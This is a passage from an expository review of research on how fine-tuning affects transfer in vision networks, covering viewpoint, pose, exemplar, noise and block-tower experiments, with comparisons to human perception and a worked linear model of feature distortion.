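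The typical specialisation score rose as the networks saw more combinations, and it was higher in the networks with separate layers. The results on the missing combinations followed the same two patterns. Madan and colleagues suggest that shared layers hinder specialisation because they must keep information about the direction, while recognising cars requires units that don't respond to it. The evidence is a correlation, so the specialised units could be a by-product of whatever makes a network generalise. The scores could still be used to check whether fine-tuning on one view makes the units that distinguish the kettles less invariant.

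### Four ranges of camera position

Luo and Müller (2025), in *Viewpoint Diversity Improves Convolutional Neural Network Generalization and Robustness*, varied the range of viewpoints directly. They rendered 1,544 objects from 32 categories and made four training sets of 185,000 images each. In the narrowest, the camera always looked from the same direction, while in the widest it could be anywhere around the object. They trained one ResNet-18 from scratch on each set, then tested all four on one further set of views, which lay outside the camera's range in the first three training sets:

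| Range of the two camera angles in training | Accuracy on the further views |
|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 15.6% |
| 108° by 72° | 28.9% |
| 216° by 108° | 62.2% |
| All directions | 90.3% |

The last figure comes from a network trained on all viewpoints, so it indicates what training on the right views can achieve, not how well a network generalises to new ones. On new images from their own training ranges, the network trained on one direction reached 99.3% and the one trained on all directions reached 93.0%. A test on familiar viewpoints alone would therefore have ranked the narrowest training set above the widest.

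Guessing among 32 equally common categories would give about 3% accuracy. After correcting for this, the network trained on a single direction was only 0.13 times as accurate on the further views as on familiar ones. A network trained from scratch starts near chance on both kinds of view, so this figure also estimates how much of the gain from training transferred. The share is low, but some learning transferred even from a single direction.

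A wider range also brings the training views closer to the test views, and Luo and Müller's comparison can't separate this effect from the benefit of variety itself. However, Madan and colleagues' control experiment suggests that closeness is not the whole explanation. With only one network per range, small differences could be due to chance, but a rise from 16% to 62% probably isn't.

Luo and Müller also claim that training on diverse viewpoints makes networks more robust to damaged images, such as blurred ones, but their figures support this less clearly. On familiar views, mild damage lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 62.7% for the network trained on one direction, and from 93.0% to 37.1% for the network trained on all directions. On the further views, the second network did better on damaged images, with 34.4% against 7.6%, but it was already far ahead on undamaged ones. Training on diverse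 viewpoints clearly helped networks handle new viewpoints, but these figures give little reason to expect it to help with blur.

### Unusual poses after large-scale pre-training

Networks used in practice have usually been trained on far more than a few thousand cars. Abbas and Deny, in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, tested 38 existing networks on ObjectPose, a set of 27,540 pictures of 17 computer-modelled objects. They rotated each object around one axis at a time and compared accuracy on unusual poses with accuracy within 10 degrees of upright. They chose objects that a standard network recognised more than 90% of the time when upright, so unfamiliarity with the objects can't explain much of the drop in accuracy on unusual poses.

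Every network did worse on the unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. The most robust network, an EfficientNet trained with a method called Noisy Student, had learned from 300 million images before it was fine-tuned on ImageNet. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection of about a million images were among the worst on unusual poses, and those trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better.

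More training data was not enough by itself. A smaller EfficientNet trained by the same method on the same 300 million images did no better than many networks trained on less data. SWAG, which Meta researchers pre-trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, did not beat the best EfficientNet. Abbas and Deny note that the EfficientNet's training included artificially rotated and slanted images, whereas SWAG's included only cropped and flipped ones.

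Rotated images helped with some changes more than others. The Noisy Student networks performed very well when the whole picture turned, less well when only the object turned within the image plane, against an upright background, and worst when the object turned in depth. But for most networks, rotation in depth was only slightly harder than rotation in the plane, so the surfaces hidden by turning an object in depth don't account for most of the drop in performance.

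The effects of these changes also compounded. When Abbas and Deny rotated objects around all three axes and changed their size, the networks' accuracy fell by between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, the combined accuracy was close to the accuracy on rotated objects multiplied by the accuracy on resized objects. Under this rule, a network that scores 80% on one change and 90% on the other would score 72% on both together. Testing a fine-tuned network on each change separately would therefore overstate its performance when several occur at once.

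The losses were smaller on real objects. Abbas and Deny tested the networks on about 10,000 images from CO3D, a collection of videos in which people walked around everyday objects. Accuracy averaged 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large collections did nearly as well on CO3D as on the ordinary photographs. People who walk around a chair rarely film it from underneath, so the videos contain fewer unusual views than ObjectPose. The smaller loss may be more relevant to users who photograph objects by hand.

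Neither figure measures the effect of fine-tuning. Many of these networks had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, but Abbas and Deny tested them only afterwards. The versions of CLIP in the study were not fine-tuned on ImageNet, and they did worse on unusual poses than other networks pre-trained on comparably large datasets. This doesn't support the idea that fine-tuning on ImageNet caused the weakness, but it doesn't refute it either, because CLIP also differs from the other networks in how it was trained and how it names objects.

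### Viewing time and multimodal models

Abbas and Deny had no human scores for comparison. Ollikka and colleagues supplied them in the two-choice test of odd poses, where people with unlimited time far outperformed five networks fine-tuned on ImageNet. They also limited how long people could look. Twelve people saw each picture for 150 milliseconds and twelve others for 40, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise to interrupt further processing. The researchers gave the same test to seven models that handle both images and text:

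| Viewer | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five fine-tuned networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
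| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain the networks' low scores. When Ollikka and colleagues turned the same kind of rendered object by only 10 degrees from its usual pose, the five networks scored between 91.1% and 100%.

When people saw each image for only 40 milliseconds, they scored about 20 points lower on unusual poses than on upright ones, and their score was close to the networks' average. However, they made different mistakes, so the similar scores don't show that people and networks recognise objects in the same way. The five networks averaged 80.0% on poses that EfficientNet had recognised and 54.2% on those it had misclassified, while people found the two sets about equally hard. All five networks misclassified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but most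 people identified it even after a glimpse. People had more trouble with a jellyfish whose outline resembled a lampshade, which the networks could identify from the pattern on its surface.

Extra time helps people recognise unusual views, which suggests that they keep processing the image after the first signals have passed through the visual system. Ollikka and colleagues consider that people might gather more evidence from the image, send signals back from later visual areas to earlier ones, or move their eyes to inspect each part in turn. Eye movements and exchanges with other brain regions probably start too late to explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, though they could contribute afterwards. The five networks pass each image through their layers once, so they can't spend longer on a difficult view.

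The two Gemini models scored nearly as well as people with unlimited time. This may be because they received both candidate names with the picture and could check which fitted better, whereas the five image-only networks scored all the ImageNet categories without knowing which two were on offer. But GPT-4o and the Claude models also received the names and did much worse than Gemini, so having the names isn't enough to explain the result. Ollikka and colleagues also suggest that Gemini may have learned from different training data. Claude 3 Opus may have scored low partly because the researchers counted any reply other than one of the two names as an error.

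Gemini's results show that a model can recognise everyday objects in odd poses almost as well as people do. But the test only required choosing between two everyday names. It did not require distinguishing between two similar kettles, a finer task in which people's own recognition depends more on viewpoint. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and their developers have since released several newer generations, so the differences between companies may no longer hold.

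## New exemplars and new categories

A kettle that someone has turned on the bench is still the kettle from the training photographs. A customer's kettle of the same model is a different object, and a kettle of another model requires a distinction that the network never had to learn. The cases form a ladder of novelty:

| What is new at test | In the kettle shop |
|---|---|
| A photograph of a trained individual | Another frontal picture of the shop's own kettle A |
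| An individual of a trained category | A customer's kettle of model A |
| A related category | Telling kettle model C from model D |
| An unrelated category | Telling two models of toaster apart |

At each step, less of what the network learned remains useful. In another picture of the shop's own kettle, even the scratch on its side still identifies it. The network can identify the customer's kettle only by the features of model A. Those features don't separate C from D, but sensitivity to small differences between spouts may still help. With toasters, only something very general could help, such as a tolerance for reflections on steel. No agreed scale measures how related two categories are, so the boundary between the last two steps is a matter of judgement.

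New categories also need a different kind of test, because the readout has no output for model C. Researchers can ask whether two pictures show the same category, or train a new readout. In face recognition, every person is a category with one member, so the ladder has no step for a new individual of a trained category. A new person counts as a new related category.

### Owls and wading birds

In *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg trained students on photographs of ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird. Half the students learned to name each owl species but called every wading bird simply a "wading bird", and the other half did the reverse. Everyone saw owls and wading birds equally often. Before the training and on the seventh day, the students judged whether two birds, shown in quick succession for 150 milliseconds each,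 belonged to the same species.

The table gives the seventh-day scores as $d'$, a measure from signal detection theory. "Family only" refers to the students who had learned only the general name for those birds.

| Birds tested | Names learned | Trained photographs | New photographs, trained species | New species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Species | 4.24 | 2.81 | 1.90 |
| Owls | Family only | 2.35 | 1.85 | 1.67 |
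| Wading birds | Species | 4.02 | 2.37 | 2.24 |
| Wading birds | Family only | 2.07 | 1.85 | 1.87 |

Learning the species gave an average advantage across the two families of 1.92 on the trained photographs, 0.74 on new photographs of the same species and 0.30 on new species. The new photographs came from field guides and websites, so most of them probably showed other individual birds.

The students had seen the trained photographs repeatedly, so much of the advantage on them could come from remembering those particular pictures. The new photographs of trained species are therefore the better comparison. About 40% of the advantage on these new photographs carried over to new species, compared with 16% of the advantage on the trained photographs.

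Broken down by family, the advantage on new species was statistically reliable for wading birds but not for owls, even though the owl group had gained more on new photographs of the species it knew. Only 21 students finished, 11 in the owl group and 10 in the other, so the difference may not mean much. Tanaka and colleagues also excluded seven students who failed to learn the first six species on the first day, so the results come from fairly quick learners.

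Seeing the birds without learning their species also helped, but mostly with the photographs used in training. Students who had learned only the family name improved from 1.66 to 2.21 on those photographs. On new photographs they scored 1.85, close to where everyone had started on the trained ones. That score also bears on transfer to new categories, because the students who called all wading birds by one name had spent the week learning to tell owls apart. Their owl training did not clearly help with wading birds, although the experiment had no untrained group for comparison.

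### A network model of the bird experiment

Nguyen and Cottrell (2005), in *Owls and Wading Birds*, tried to reproduce these results with small neural networks. They replaced the birds with Greebles, computer-made figures that psychologists use to train people on unfamiliar objects. Symmetrical Greebles represented one family and asymmetrical Greebles the other. Each Greeble shape counted as a species, and its exemplars differed only in surface texture and a shift of two or three pixels, so they varied much less than photographs of real owls do.

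The first version of the model had two modules. One learned general categories such as cup, can and symmetrical Greeble, and the other learned to identify individual faces. Nguyen and Cottrell then trained the networks further on Greebles, teaching them to name the species of Greebles in one family but only the family of those in the other. This fine-tuning was small in scale, since each module had just 20 units between its input and output.

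They estimated how well a network could tell two species apart from the correlations between its internal responses to pictures:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar s_{11} + \bar s_{22}) - \bar s_{12}.$$

Here $\bar s_{11}$ and $\bar s_{22}$ are the average correlations between pictures of the same species, and $\bar s_{12}$ is the average correlation between pictures of different species. $D$ is large when pictures of the same species produce similar responses and pictures of different species do not.

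Training the networks on species names reproduced the advantage seen in people, including on new textures and new species. But on the Greebles that the networks had learned only as a family, $D$ fell below its level before training, whereas the students had improved slightly on the corresponding birds. $D$ fell because the general module had learned to produce the same output for all of these Greebles, which made their features more alike.

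Nguyen and Cottrell matched the human pattern only after they added an autoencoder, a module that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version and so has to keep the differences between pictures. They regard it as a model of mere exposure. The match is weak evidence that the brain has such a component, because they added it after the first version had failed. The first version's failure is more informative about fine-tuning, because training on coarse labels made the network discard distinctions that the labels didn't require. If the kettle shop trained a network only to separate kettles from toasters, the network could become worse at telling kettle A from kettle B.

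### Faces of new people

People are poor at recognising strangers across photographs. In an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues, participants sorted photographs of two people into piles, one for each person they thought they saw. Participants who knew the two people made two piles, while those who didn't made seven on average. The second group seldom put different people in one pile, but they often failed to notice that two pictures showed the same person. Some psychologists concluded that each face varies in its own way, so the brain has to learn every face almost from scratch.

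Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut, in *Computational insights into human perceptual expertise for familiar and unfamiliar face recognition*, tested this idea with three versions of VGG-16, the 16-layer design that Yovel and colleagues used in their study of upside-down faces. They pre-trained one on faces and another on 584 object categories, using about the same number of images for each, and left the third with random weights. They measured whether each network produced more similar features for two photographs of the same unfamiliar person than for photographs of two different people.

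At the next-to-last layer, the network pre-trained on faces had a $d'$ above 3 on people it had never seen, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98. The other two networks stayed below 0.7, or an AUC of about 0.69. A large part of what the face network had learned about its training identities therefore applied to strangers. The amount grew with the number of people in pre-training, by roughly equal steps when that number rose from 1% of the collection to 10% and then to 100%. (More people also meant more photographs, so the experiment doesn't separate the two.)

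Blauch and colleagues used fine-tuning to simulate getting to know a person. They trained the last three layers of each network to identify the new people from labelled photographs. With as few as 10 photographs of a person, the face network correctly identified at least 75% of that person's other photographs, and with as few as 25 it identified all of them. The object network remained below 90% for most people, even after more than 50 photographs of each.

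A further experiment varied how many layers fine-tuning could change. For the face network, adjusting the whole network or only the readout made no significant difference. Its features already separated people well, so the readout needed only enough labelled photographs of each new person to learn which features went with that name. The object network did better when fine-tuning also changed the earlier layers, because its features lacked some of the distinctions needed to tell faces apart.

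| Pre-training | Photographs of each new person | Layers trained | $d'$ at the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 10 | Readout only | about 6 |
| Faces | 400 | Readout only | about 8 |
| Objects | 400 | All | about 5 |

All these scores are nearly perfect (a $d'$ of 5 corresponds to an AUC of 0.9998), so their ranking means more than the differences between them. The object network did not match the face network, even with forty times as much data and all its weights adjustable.

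The network's ability to recognise unfamiliar people came mostly from pre-training on a great many faces. Blauch and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning on 10 or 100 people improves recognition of other people, which would be the closer parallel to a narrow training set. On difficult pairs of Australian celebrity faces, 23 students at first scored slightly but not significantly better than the face network. They scored significantly better when they repeated the same pairs, even without being told the answers. The pairs had been selected for difficulty using another face network, which may have put the tested network at a disadvantage.

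### Seeing objects through noise

The bird and face experiments had no comparison between people and networks that learned from the same pictures. Jang and Tong (2025), in *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks*, made one using objects hidden in visual noise, the random speckle of a badly tuned television. They blended each photograph $S$ with a noise image $N$:

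$$T = wS + (1-w)N.$$

The picture is clear at $w = 1$ and pure noise at $w = 0$. A threshold is the value of $w$ at which a viewer reaches a given accuracy (57% for the human participants), so a lower threshold means the viewer tolerates more noise.

The photographs showed eight categories of animals (bear, bison, elephant, hamster, hare, lion, owl and tabby cat) and eight of inanimate objects (airliner, couch, jeep, schooner, speedboat, sports car, table lamp and teapot). The training set had 50 greyscale photographs of each category, 800 in all. In the first experiment, 20 people watched each photograph emerge slowly from noise, stopped it when they felt sure and chose one of the 16 category names. They then marked the parts of the picture that had helped them and received feedback. In tests before and after training, they saw new photographs for a fifth of a second each.

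The six networks were AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, all pre-trained on clear ImageNet photographs. Jang and Tong fine-tuned them on the same 800 photographs with $w$ varying at random between 0.2 and 1.

Both people and networks improved significantly on new photographs of the trained categories. The networks improved far more because they started with much higher thresholds than people. After training on a few hundred photographs, the networks' thresholds were significantly lower than people's before practice ($t(24) = 2.39$, $p = 0.025$) and not significantly different from people's after practice ($t(24) = 0.86$, $p = 0.40$).

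### Training on only animals or only objects

This improvement could have come from learning to ignore speckle, which should help with any object. Or the learners could have learned what remains visible of a bison or a teapot when noise covers most of it, which should help only with those categories. To find out which, Jang and Tong trained 16 new people on only the animals and 16 on only the inanimate objects, with 400 photographs each, and tested everyone on both.

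| People trained on | Change on animals | Change on inanimate objects | Was the change larger for the trained kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | Improved in all 16 people ($t = 8.23$, $p < 0.0001$) | Not significant ($t = 0.81$, $p = 0.43$) | Yes ($F = 26.4$, $p = 0.0001$) |
| Inanimate objects | Not significant ($t = 0.59$, $p = 0.56$) | Improved in 13 of 16 people ($t = 4.30$, $p = 0.0006$) | Uncertain ($F = 3.09$, $p = 0.099$) |

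The last column gives the interaction, which tests directly whether the trained kind gained more than the untrained kind. The interaction is clearly significant in the animal group but does not reach the usual 0.05 threshold in the other group. The evidence for specificity in that second group is therefore weaker than its two separate results, one significant and one not, suggest. Neither group shows positive evidence of transfer to the untrained kind.

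In the networks, by contrast, training on one kind lowered thresholds a great deal for that kind and moderately for the other. On the trained kind, they did about as well as people with the same training ($p = 0.057$ for animals and 0.47 for inanimate objects). Networks trained on the other kind needed considerably clearer pictures ($t(5) = 5.63$, $p = 0.0024$ for animals, and $t(5) = 8.40$, $p = 0.0004$ for inanimate objects), but still did much better than before any noise training.

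Unlike the people, the networks also saw 400 clear photographs of the untrained categories during fine-tuning. A network trained this way could learn to treat noise as a sign of a trained category and misclassify a noisy image of a teapot as a hamster. Jang and Tong kept this bias out of the thresholds by comparing the network's confidence only among the eight categories of the relevant kind.

### Why the networks transferred more than people

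Standard ImageNet photographs are clear, so the pre-trained networks had not learned to handle noise. Training on noisy images of animals taught them to discount the speckle, which also helped them recognise noisy jeeps and lamps. Adults have seen objects through rain and snow and in poor light all their lives. If they had already learned to discount visual noise, practice could teach them only about the particular objects.

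Jang and Tong tested this explanation by giving the networks some of the missing experience. They first trained the networks on all 16 categories in moderate noise, with $w$ between 0.6 and 1, until their thresholds were similar to those of people before practice. They then fine-tuned the networks on one kind of object in heavier noise. The networks now improved specifically on the trained kind, with significant interactions for both animals ($F(1, 5) = 17.51$, $p = 0.0086$) and inanimate objects ($F(1, 5) = 17.27$, $p = 0.0089$), and the pattern closely resembled the human one.

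The gains from the same fine-tuning can appear partly general or almost entirely specific, depending on what the network could do beforehand. The networks in this last experiment had improved on both kinds relative to the original ImageNet weights, but the general part of the gain came during the moderate-noise stage. Reports of transfer from fine-tuning are therefore hard to compare unless they also describe the pre-training.

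The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for people. The moderate-noise stage included photographs of all 16 categories, so the networks learned how particular objects, such as teapots, look in noise as well as learning about noise itself. Researchers also can't observe an adult's early encounters with snow and fog. Jang nevertheless proposes in *Ecological Vision Hypothesis* that human vision in general tolerates noise, blur and obstruction because people often meet them in everyday life.

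Animals and vehicles are very different, so Jang and Tong also tested generalisation between more similar categories. They took networks that had been through the moderate-noise stage and trained them on only four categories of one kind. In three of four cases, the networks improved only on the four categories they were trained on. The exception was the networks trained on the bison, hamster, lion and owl, which also improved on the bear, elephant, cat and hare. Jang and Tong did not run a matching experiment with people.

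Training with one type of speckle also improved the networks' performance on three other types and on pixelated or heavily compressed pictures. Some of this improvement extended to untrained categories. Performance on blurred pictures improved very little.

### General learning in low layers, specific learning in high ones

Jang and Tong looked for the two kinds of learning in the 19 layers of VGG-19. For each layer, they correlated the response to a clear photograph with the response to the same photograph in noise. They rescaled the correlation to run from 0 to 1 and found the value of $w$ at which it reached 0.5. A low $w$ means that noise has little effect on the layer's response.

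In the standard network, training on either kind of object made the first four layers more stable for both kinds. The benefit grew from layer to layer, then held steady up to about layer 12. From layer 13 onwards, responses to the trained kind became still more resistant to noise, while responses to the untrained kind lost some of the protection they had in the middle layers. Part of that loss could come from the clear photographs of untrained categories. If the network had learned to associate noise with animals, noise would push its response to a teapot towards its response to an animal.

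After the moderate-noise stage, further training on one kind had less effect. The untrained kind gained slightly in layers 1 to 12 but lost that gain in the higher layers. The trained kind kept its larger benefit through the final layer.

Freezing layers gave stronger evidence, because it controlled where the learning could take place:

| Layers free to change in VGG-19 | Effect on the untrained kind | Effect on the trained kind |
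|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Strong improvement | Slightly stronger improvement |
| 13 to 19 | Minimal improvement | Marked improvement |

Training layers 1 to 8 made the learning more specific than training only layers 1 to 4, so learning that includes the low layers does not always generalise. The results also come from a single network design. For an engineer whose camera produces noisy pictures, the results suggest that training only the last layers would leave untrained objects almost as hard to recognise as before. With gratings, Wenliang and Seitz found that finer judgements changed the lower layers more and transferred less. Noise differs because the same speckle affects every category, so correcting it in a low layer helps with all of them.

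### Block towers, real towers and a different question

All the networks so far classified or compared images. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2-VL, a pre-trained model that takes pictures and text and answers in words. They used versions with 2 billion and 7 billion weights, and trained small added components (LoRA adapters) in both the visual and the language layers.

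The pictures showed computer-generated stacks of coloured blocks in a grey room. The first task was to judge whether a tower of two to seven blocks would fall. The second was to judge whether any other blocks in a pyramid would fall if its one red block were not there. The researchers trained each model on 10,000 pictures, usually of one task and a limited range of sizes, and averaged the results over three training runs. Before fine-tuning, the models performed at about chance on both tasks.

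For the larger model trained on towers of two to four blocks, the improvement carried this far:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| New towers of 2 to 4 blocks | 68% to 83% correct, depending on size |
| New towers of 5 to 7 blocks | Lower as towers grew, but still better than before fine-tuning |
| Photographs of real towers of 2 to 4 blocks | Above chance only for towers of 4 |
| Pyramids with a red block | No improvement |

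Taller towers are also harder for people, so failure to transfer doesn't explain all of the fall in the model's accuracy. A hundred people with no training averaged between 62% and 71% on towers of two to four blocks and between 56% and 65% on taller ones. Models trained on the taller towers did no better on them than models trained on the short ones, so in this case training on easier examples didn't reduce accuracy on the harder ones.

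The photographs kept the question and the number of blocks the same and changed only the look of the scene. On some sizes, the fine-tuned models did worse than chance. There were only 100 photographs for three sizes, so the individual scores are imprecise, but a real result below chance would mean that the model was relying on a cue that tended to indicate the wrong answer in the photographs. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned such cues, which work only in the computer-generated scenes.

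Transfer between the two tasks failed in both directions. This is more surprising for the models trained on pyramids, because predicting what happens to a three-block pyramid when its red block is removed involves judging whether the other two will stand. Models trained on 5,000 pictures of each task did well on both, with only a slight loss in performance, so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure. They also did somewhat better on the real towers, though not at every size. Nobody trained new readouts on the single-task models, so it is unclear whether they lacked the features needed for the other task or had them and didn't use them. Both models are small by current standards, and Schulze Buschoff and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would transfer more.

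In a further experiment, they replaced the correct answers for the short towers with people's guesses, which were right only 63.5% of the time. They then used Cohen's $\kappa$ to measure how much more the models agreed with people than would be expected by chance, given the accuracy of each. A $\kappa$ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

| Answers used in training | Short and tall towers | Real towers | Pyramids |
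|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| People's guesses | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

On the computer-generated towers, the model trained on people's guesses was slightly less accurate than the model trained on correct answers, but it was more accurate on the real ones. One possible reason is that people's guesses, including the wrong ones, follow cues such as an obvious lean, which look similar in computer-generated images and photographs. A model trained on correct answers can learn any cue that works in the grey room. Neither kind of training helped with the pyramids.

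## Why fine-tuning ties learning to its training images

A model trained only on computer-generated towers can get its training answers right with cues that fail on photographs. Any training on a narrow set carries this risk, even if only the readout changes. The risk can't explain why full fine-tuning did worse than readout-only training on unfamiliar images in the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, because both methods used the same training images. They attribute the difference to feature distortion, in which full fine-tuning changes features more for images that resemble the training set than for other images. The network uses the same readout for both, and training fits it to the changed features.

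### A network with three weights

A network with two inputs, one feature and a readout is enough to show the effect. Its prediction is

$$f = v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2).$$

Let $x_1$ be the signal the kettle shop's camera gets from the spout in a front view, and $x_2$ the signal it gets from the handle in a side view. The correct answer is $x_1 + x_2$. Pre-training has already produced the ideal feature, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the new readout starts at $v = 0$. The training set is a single front view with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so the correct answer is 1.

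Readout-only training raises $v$ to 1. The network then also gives the correct answer for a side view with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, although it never trained on one.

Full fine-tuning can change all three weights to reduce the squared error, $(1 - vb_1)^2$. Under gradient flow, which is training in infinitely small steps, they change at these rates:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(1-vb_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(1-vb_1)\,v, \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0.$$

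The weight $b_2$ stays at 1 because it multiplies an input that is zero in the training image. The other two rates imply that $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow equally fast, so $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its initial value of 1. Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$. Putting $v = 1/b_1$ into $b_1^2 - v^2 = 1$ gives $b_1^4 - b_1^2 - 1 = 0$, so $b_1 \approx 1.272$ and $v \approx 0.786$.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $v$ | Answer, front view | Answer, side view |
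|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Readout-only training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 | 1 | 0.786 |

Both methods fit the training image perfectly, but after full fine-tuning the answer for the side view has moved only 79% of the way to the correct one, so the learning is partly specific to the training image. The growth of $b_1$ reduced how much the readout had to change to fit that image, and the side view doesn't benefit from this growth. Stopping early wouldn't help, because the answer for the side view equals $v$, which is lower at every earlier point in training.

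The fine-tuned feature still responds to the handle exactly as before, so a fresh readout trained on side views would reach $v = 1$ and answer correctly. By the fresh-readout test, this is a failure of transfer rather than damage to the features. Transfer fails because the front view now requires a readout of 0.786, while the side view requires 1.

Full fine-tuning can also generalise better than readout-only training. If pre-training had left $b_1$ at 0.8, readout-only training would end at $v = 1.25$ and overshoot on the side view by 0.25. Full fine-tuning would end at $b_1 \approx 1.170$ and $v \approx 0.854$, and undershoot by only 0.146. Its error is smaller because it corrects part of the fault in the feature, whereas readout-only training has to compensate for all of it.

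Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks. Every update to the feature weights is a weighted sum of training images, so these updates do not change the network's response to a pattern at right angles to all of them. If the pre-trained features are perfect and the readout starts at zero or at random values, full fine-tuning makes errors outside the training images throughout training, apart from a few special alignments, while training only the readout makes none. The theorem guarantees errors for only some unfamiliar patterns. Vision networks are also nonlinear and apply the same filters across the whole image, so an update from one picture affects the response to many others.

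### Training the readout first

In the experiments with real networks, readout-only training did better than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. The two exceptions, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, closely copy the familiar sets, so distortion should matter little there. Full fine-tuning also did better on unfamiliar animals, by 71% to 66%, when Kumar and colleagues used a pre-trained network with poorer features, which corresponds to the example with $b_1 = 0.8$. Early stopping helped only slightly. Even when they used the unfamiliar images to choose when to stop, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for readout-only training.

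The theory suggests a remedy, two-stage fine-tuning, which trains the readout alone and then all the weights. In the three-weight network, the first stage brings the error to zero, so the second changes nothing and the side view stays correct. With real images some error remains after the first stage, and the second can reduce it without changing the features as much. Kumar and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

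| Training | Familiar, average | Unfamiliar, average | New animal subtypes | From sketches to other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readout only | 82.9% | 66.2% | 82.2% | 79.7% |
| Full | 85.1% | 59.3% | 77.8% | 55.5% |
| Two-stage | 85.7% | 68.9% | 82.6% | 80.7% |

The test with animal subtypes comes closest to a change of exemplar. The network learned 17 categories from some kinds of animal in each, then had to classify other kinds. For example, it learned "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and was tested on brown bears and polar bears.

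Kumar and colleagues also measured how far the features moved in the animal experiment. Full fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The difference is in the predicted direction and larger than the measurement error. But the features of unfamiliar images still moved 89% as far as those of familiar images, whereas in the linear theory they don't move at all. Two-stage fine-tuning moved both by about 0.001. This fits the theory better, though it doesn't prove that the smaller movement caused the higher accuracy.

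### Challenges to feature distortion

Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) later found the opposite ranking in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*. They took a vision transformer pre-trained on 14 million images, fine-tuned it on one of the six styles in DomainNet, which include sketches, clip art and photographs, and tested it on the others. On unfamiliar styles, full fine-tuning scored highest, averaging 73%, and readout-only training scored lowest, averaging 61%. Five methods that train only a small number of weights did about as well as full fine-tuning. These are the best scores at any point in training, but that may not explain the reversal, because early stopping did not change the ranking for Kumar and colleagues, whose sketches came from a smaller version of DomainNet.

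The theory could explain this result if the transformer's features were poor for drawings, since full fine-tuning should then perform better. But researchers would have to identify poor features before testing on unfamiliar images, or the theory could fit either result. Kumar and colleagues did choose their weaker network by its accuracy on ImageNet. Nobody has shown how poor the features must be for the ranking to reverse.

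In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) question whether fine-tuning harms the features at all. They took networks that could already recognise many classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new style, such as sketches or cartoons. On two variants of ImageNet, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the trained classes and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the classes left out of fine-tuning.

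The features told a different story. Mai and colleagues assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average features, using separate pictures in the new style to compute the averages. By this test, which works like a simple fresh readout, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5%. The fine-tuned network could also still tell the absent classes apart when they were the only options. Its readout, however, gave the trained classes scores that were far too high. Adding one constant to the score of every absent class restored their accuracy to 47.6%, at the cost of a fall to 73.6% on the trained classes. (Mai and colleagues used the test data to choose that constant. Two methods that didn't use them reached 30.5% and 54.0%.)

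Their explanation rests on the same mathematics as feature distortion. In a two-layer linear network, one training step changes the features $z$ of an image $x$ that is not in the training set as follows:

$$z \leftarrow z - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i\,(x_i^\top x).$$

Here $x_i$ is one of the $N$ training images in the step, $g_i$ is the gradient for its features and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The product $x_i^\top x$ measures how much $x_i$ overlaps with the image $x$. In the three-weight network, the front and side views don't overlap, so the product is zero and the side view's feature doesn't change. Sketches of a trained class overlap a good deal with sketches of an absent class, so their features move together. This helps if both need the same correction, as they might when the only problem is that the network has learned from photographs. It may not help if the network needs to rely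 more on the spout to recognise a kettle from the front, but more on the handle to recognise it from the side.

The benefit was smaller when all the trained classes were animals and the absent ones included televisions and trucks, or when there were few trained classes, as in the kettle shop, which has only two. Mai and colleagues' networks started with a readout that already worked for every class, close to what Kumar and colleagues recommend, so the two sets of results are compatible. But such a readout has to remain adjustable. When Mai and colleagues froze it, accuracy on absent classes in the feature test reached only 36.3% on the ImageNet variants, and on a set of everyday objects it fell below its level before fine-tuning. Mai and colleagues suspect that the network could then lower the scores of absent classes only by altering its features.

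Biased scores can explain why a network stops recognising a third kettle model that it could identify before fine-tuning. They are a less likely cause of failure when kettle A is shown sideways, because the possible answers are still A and B, both of which were in the training set.

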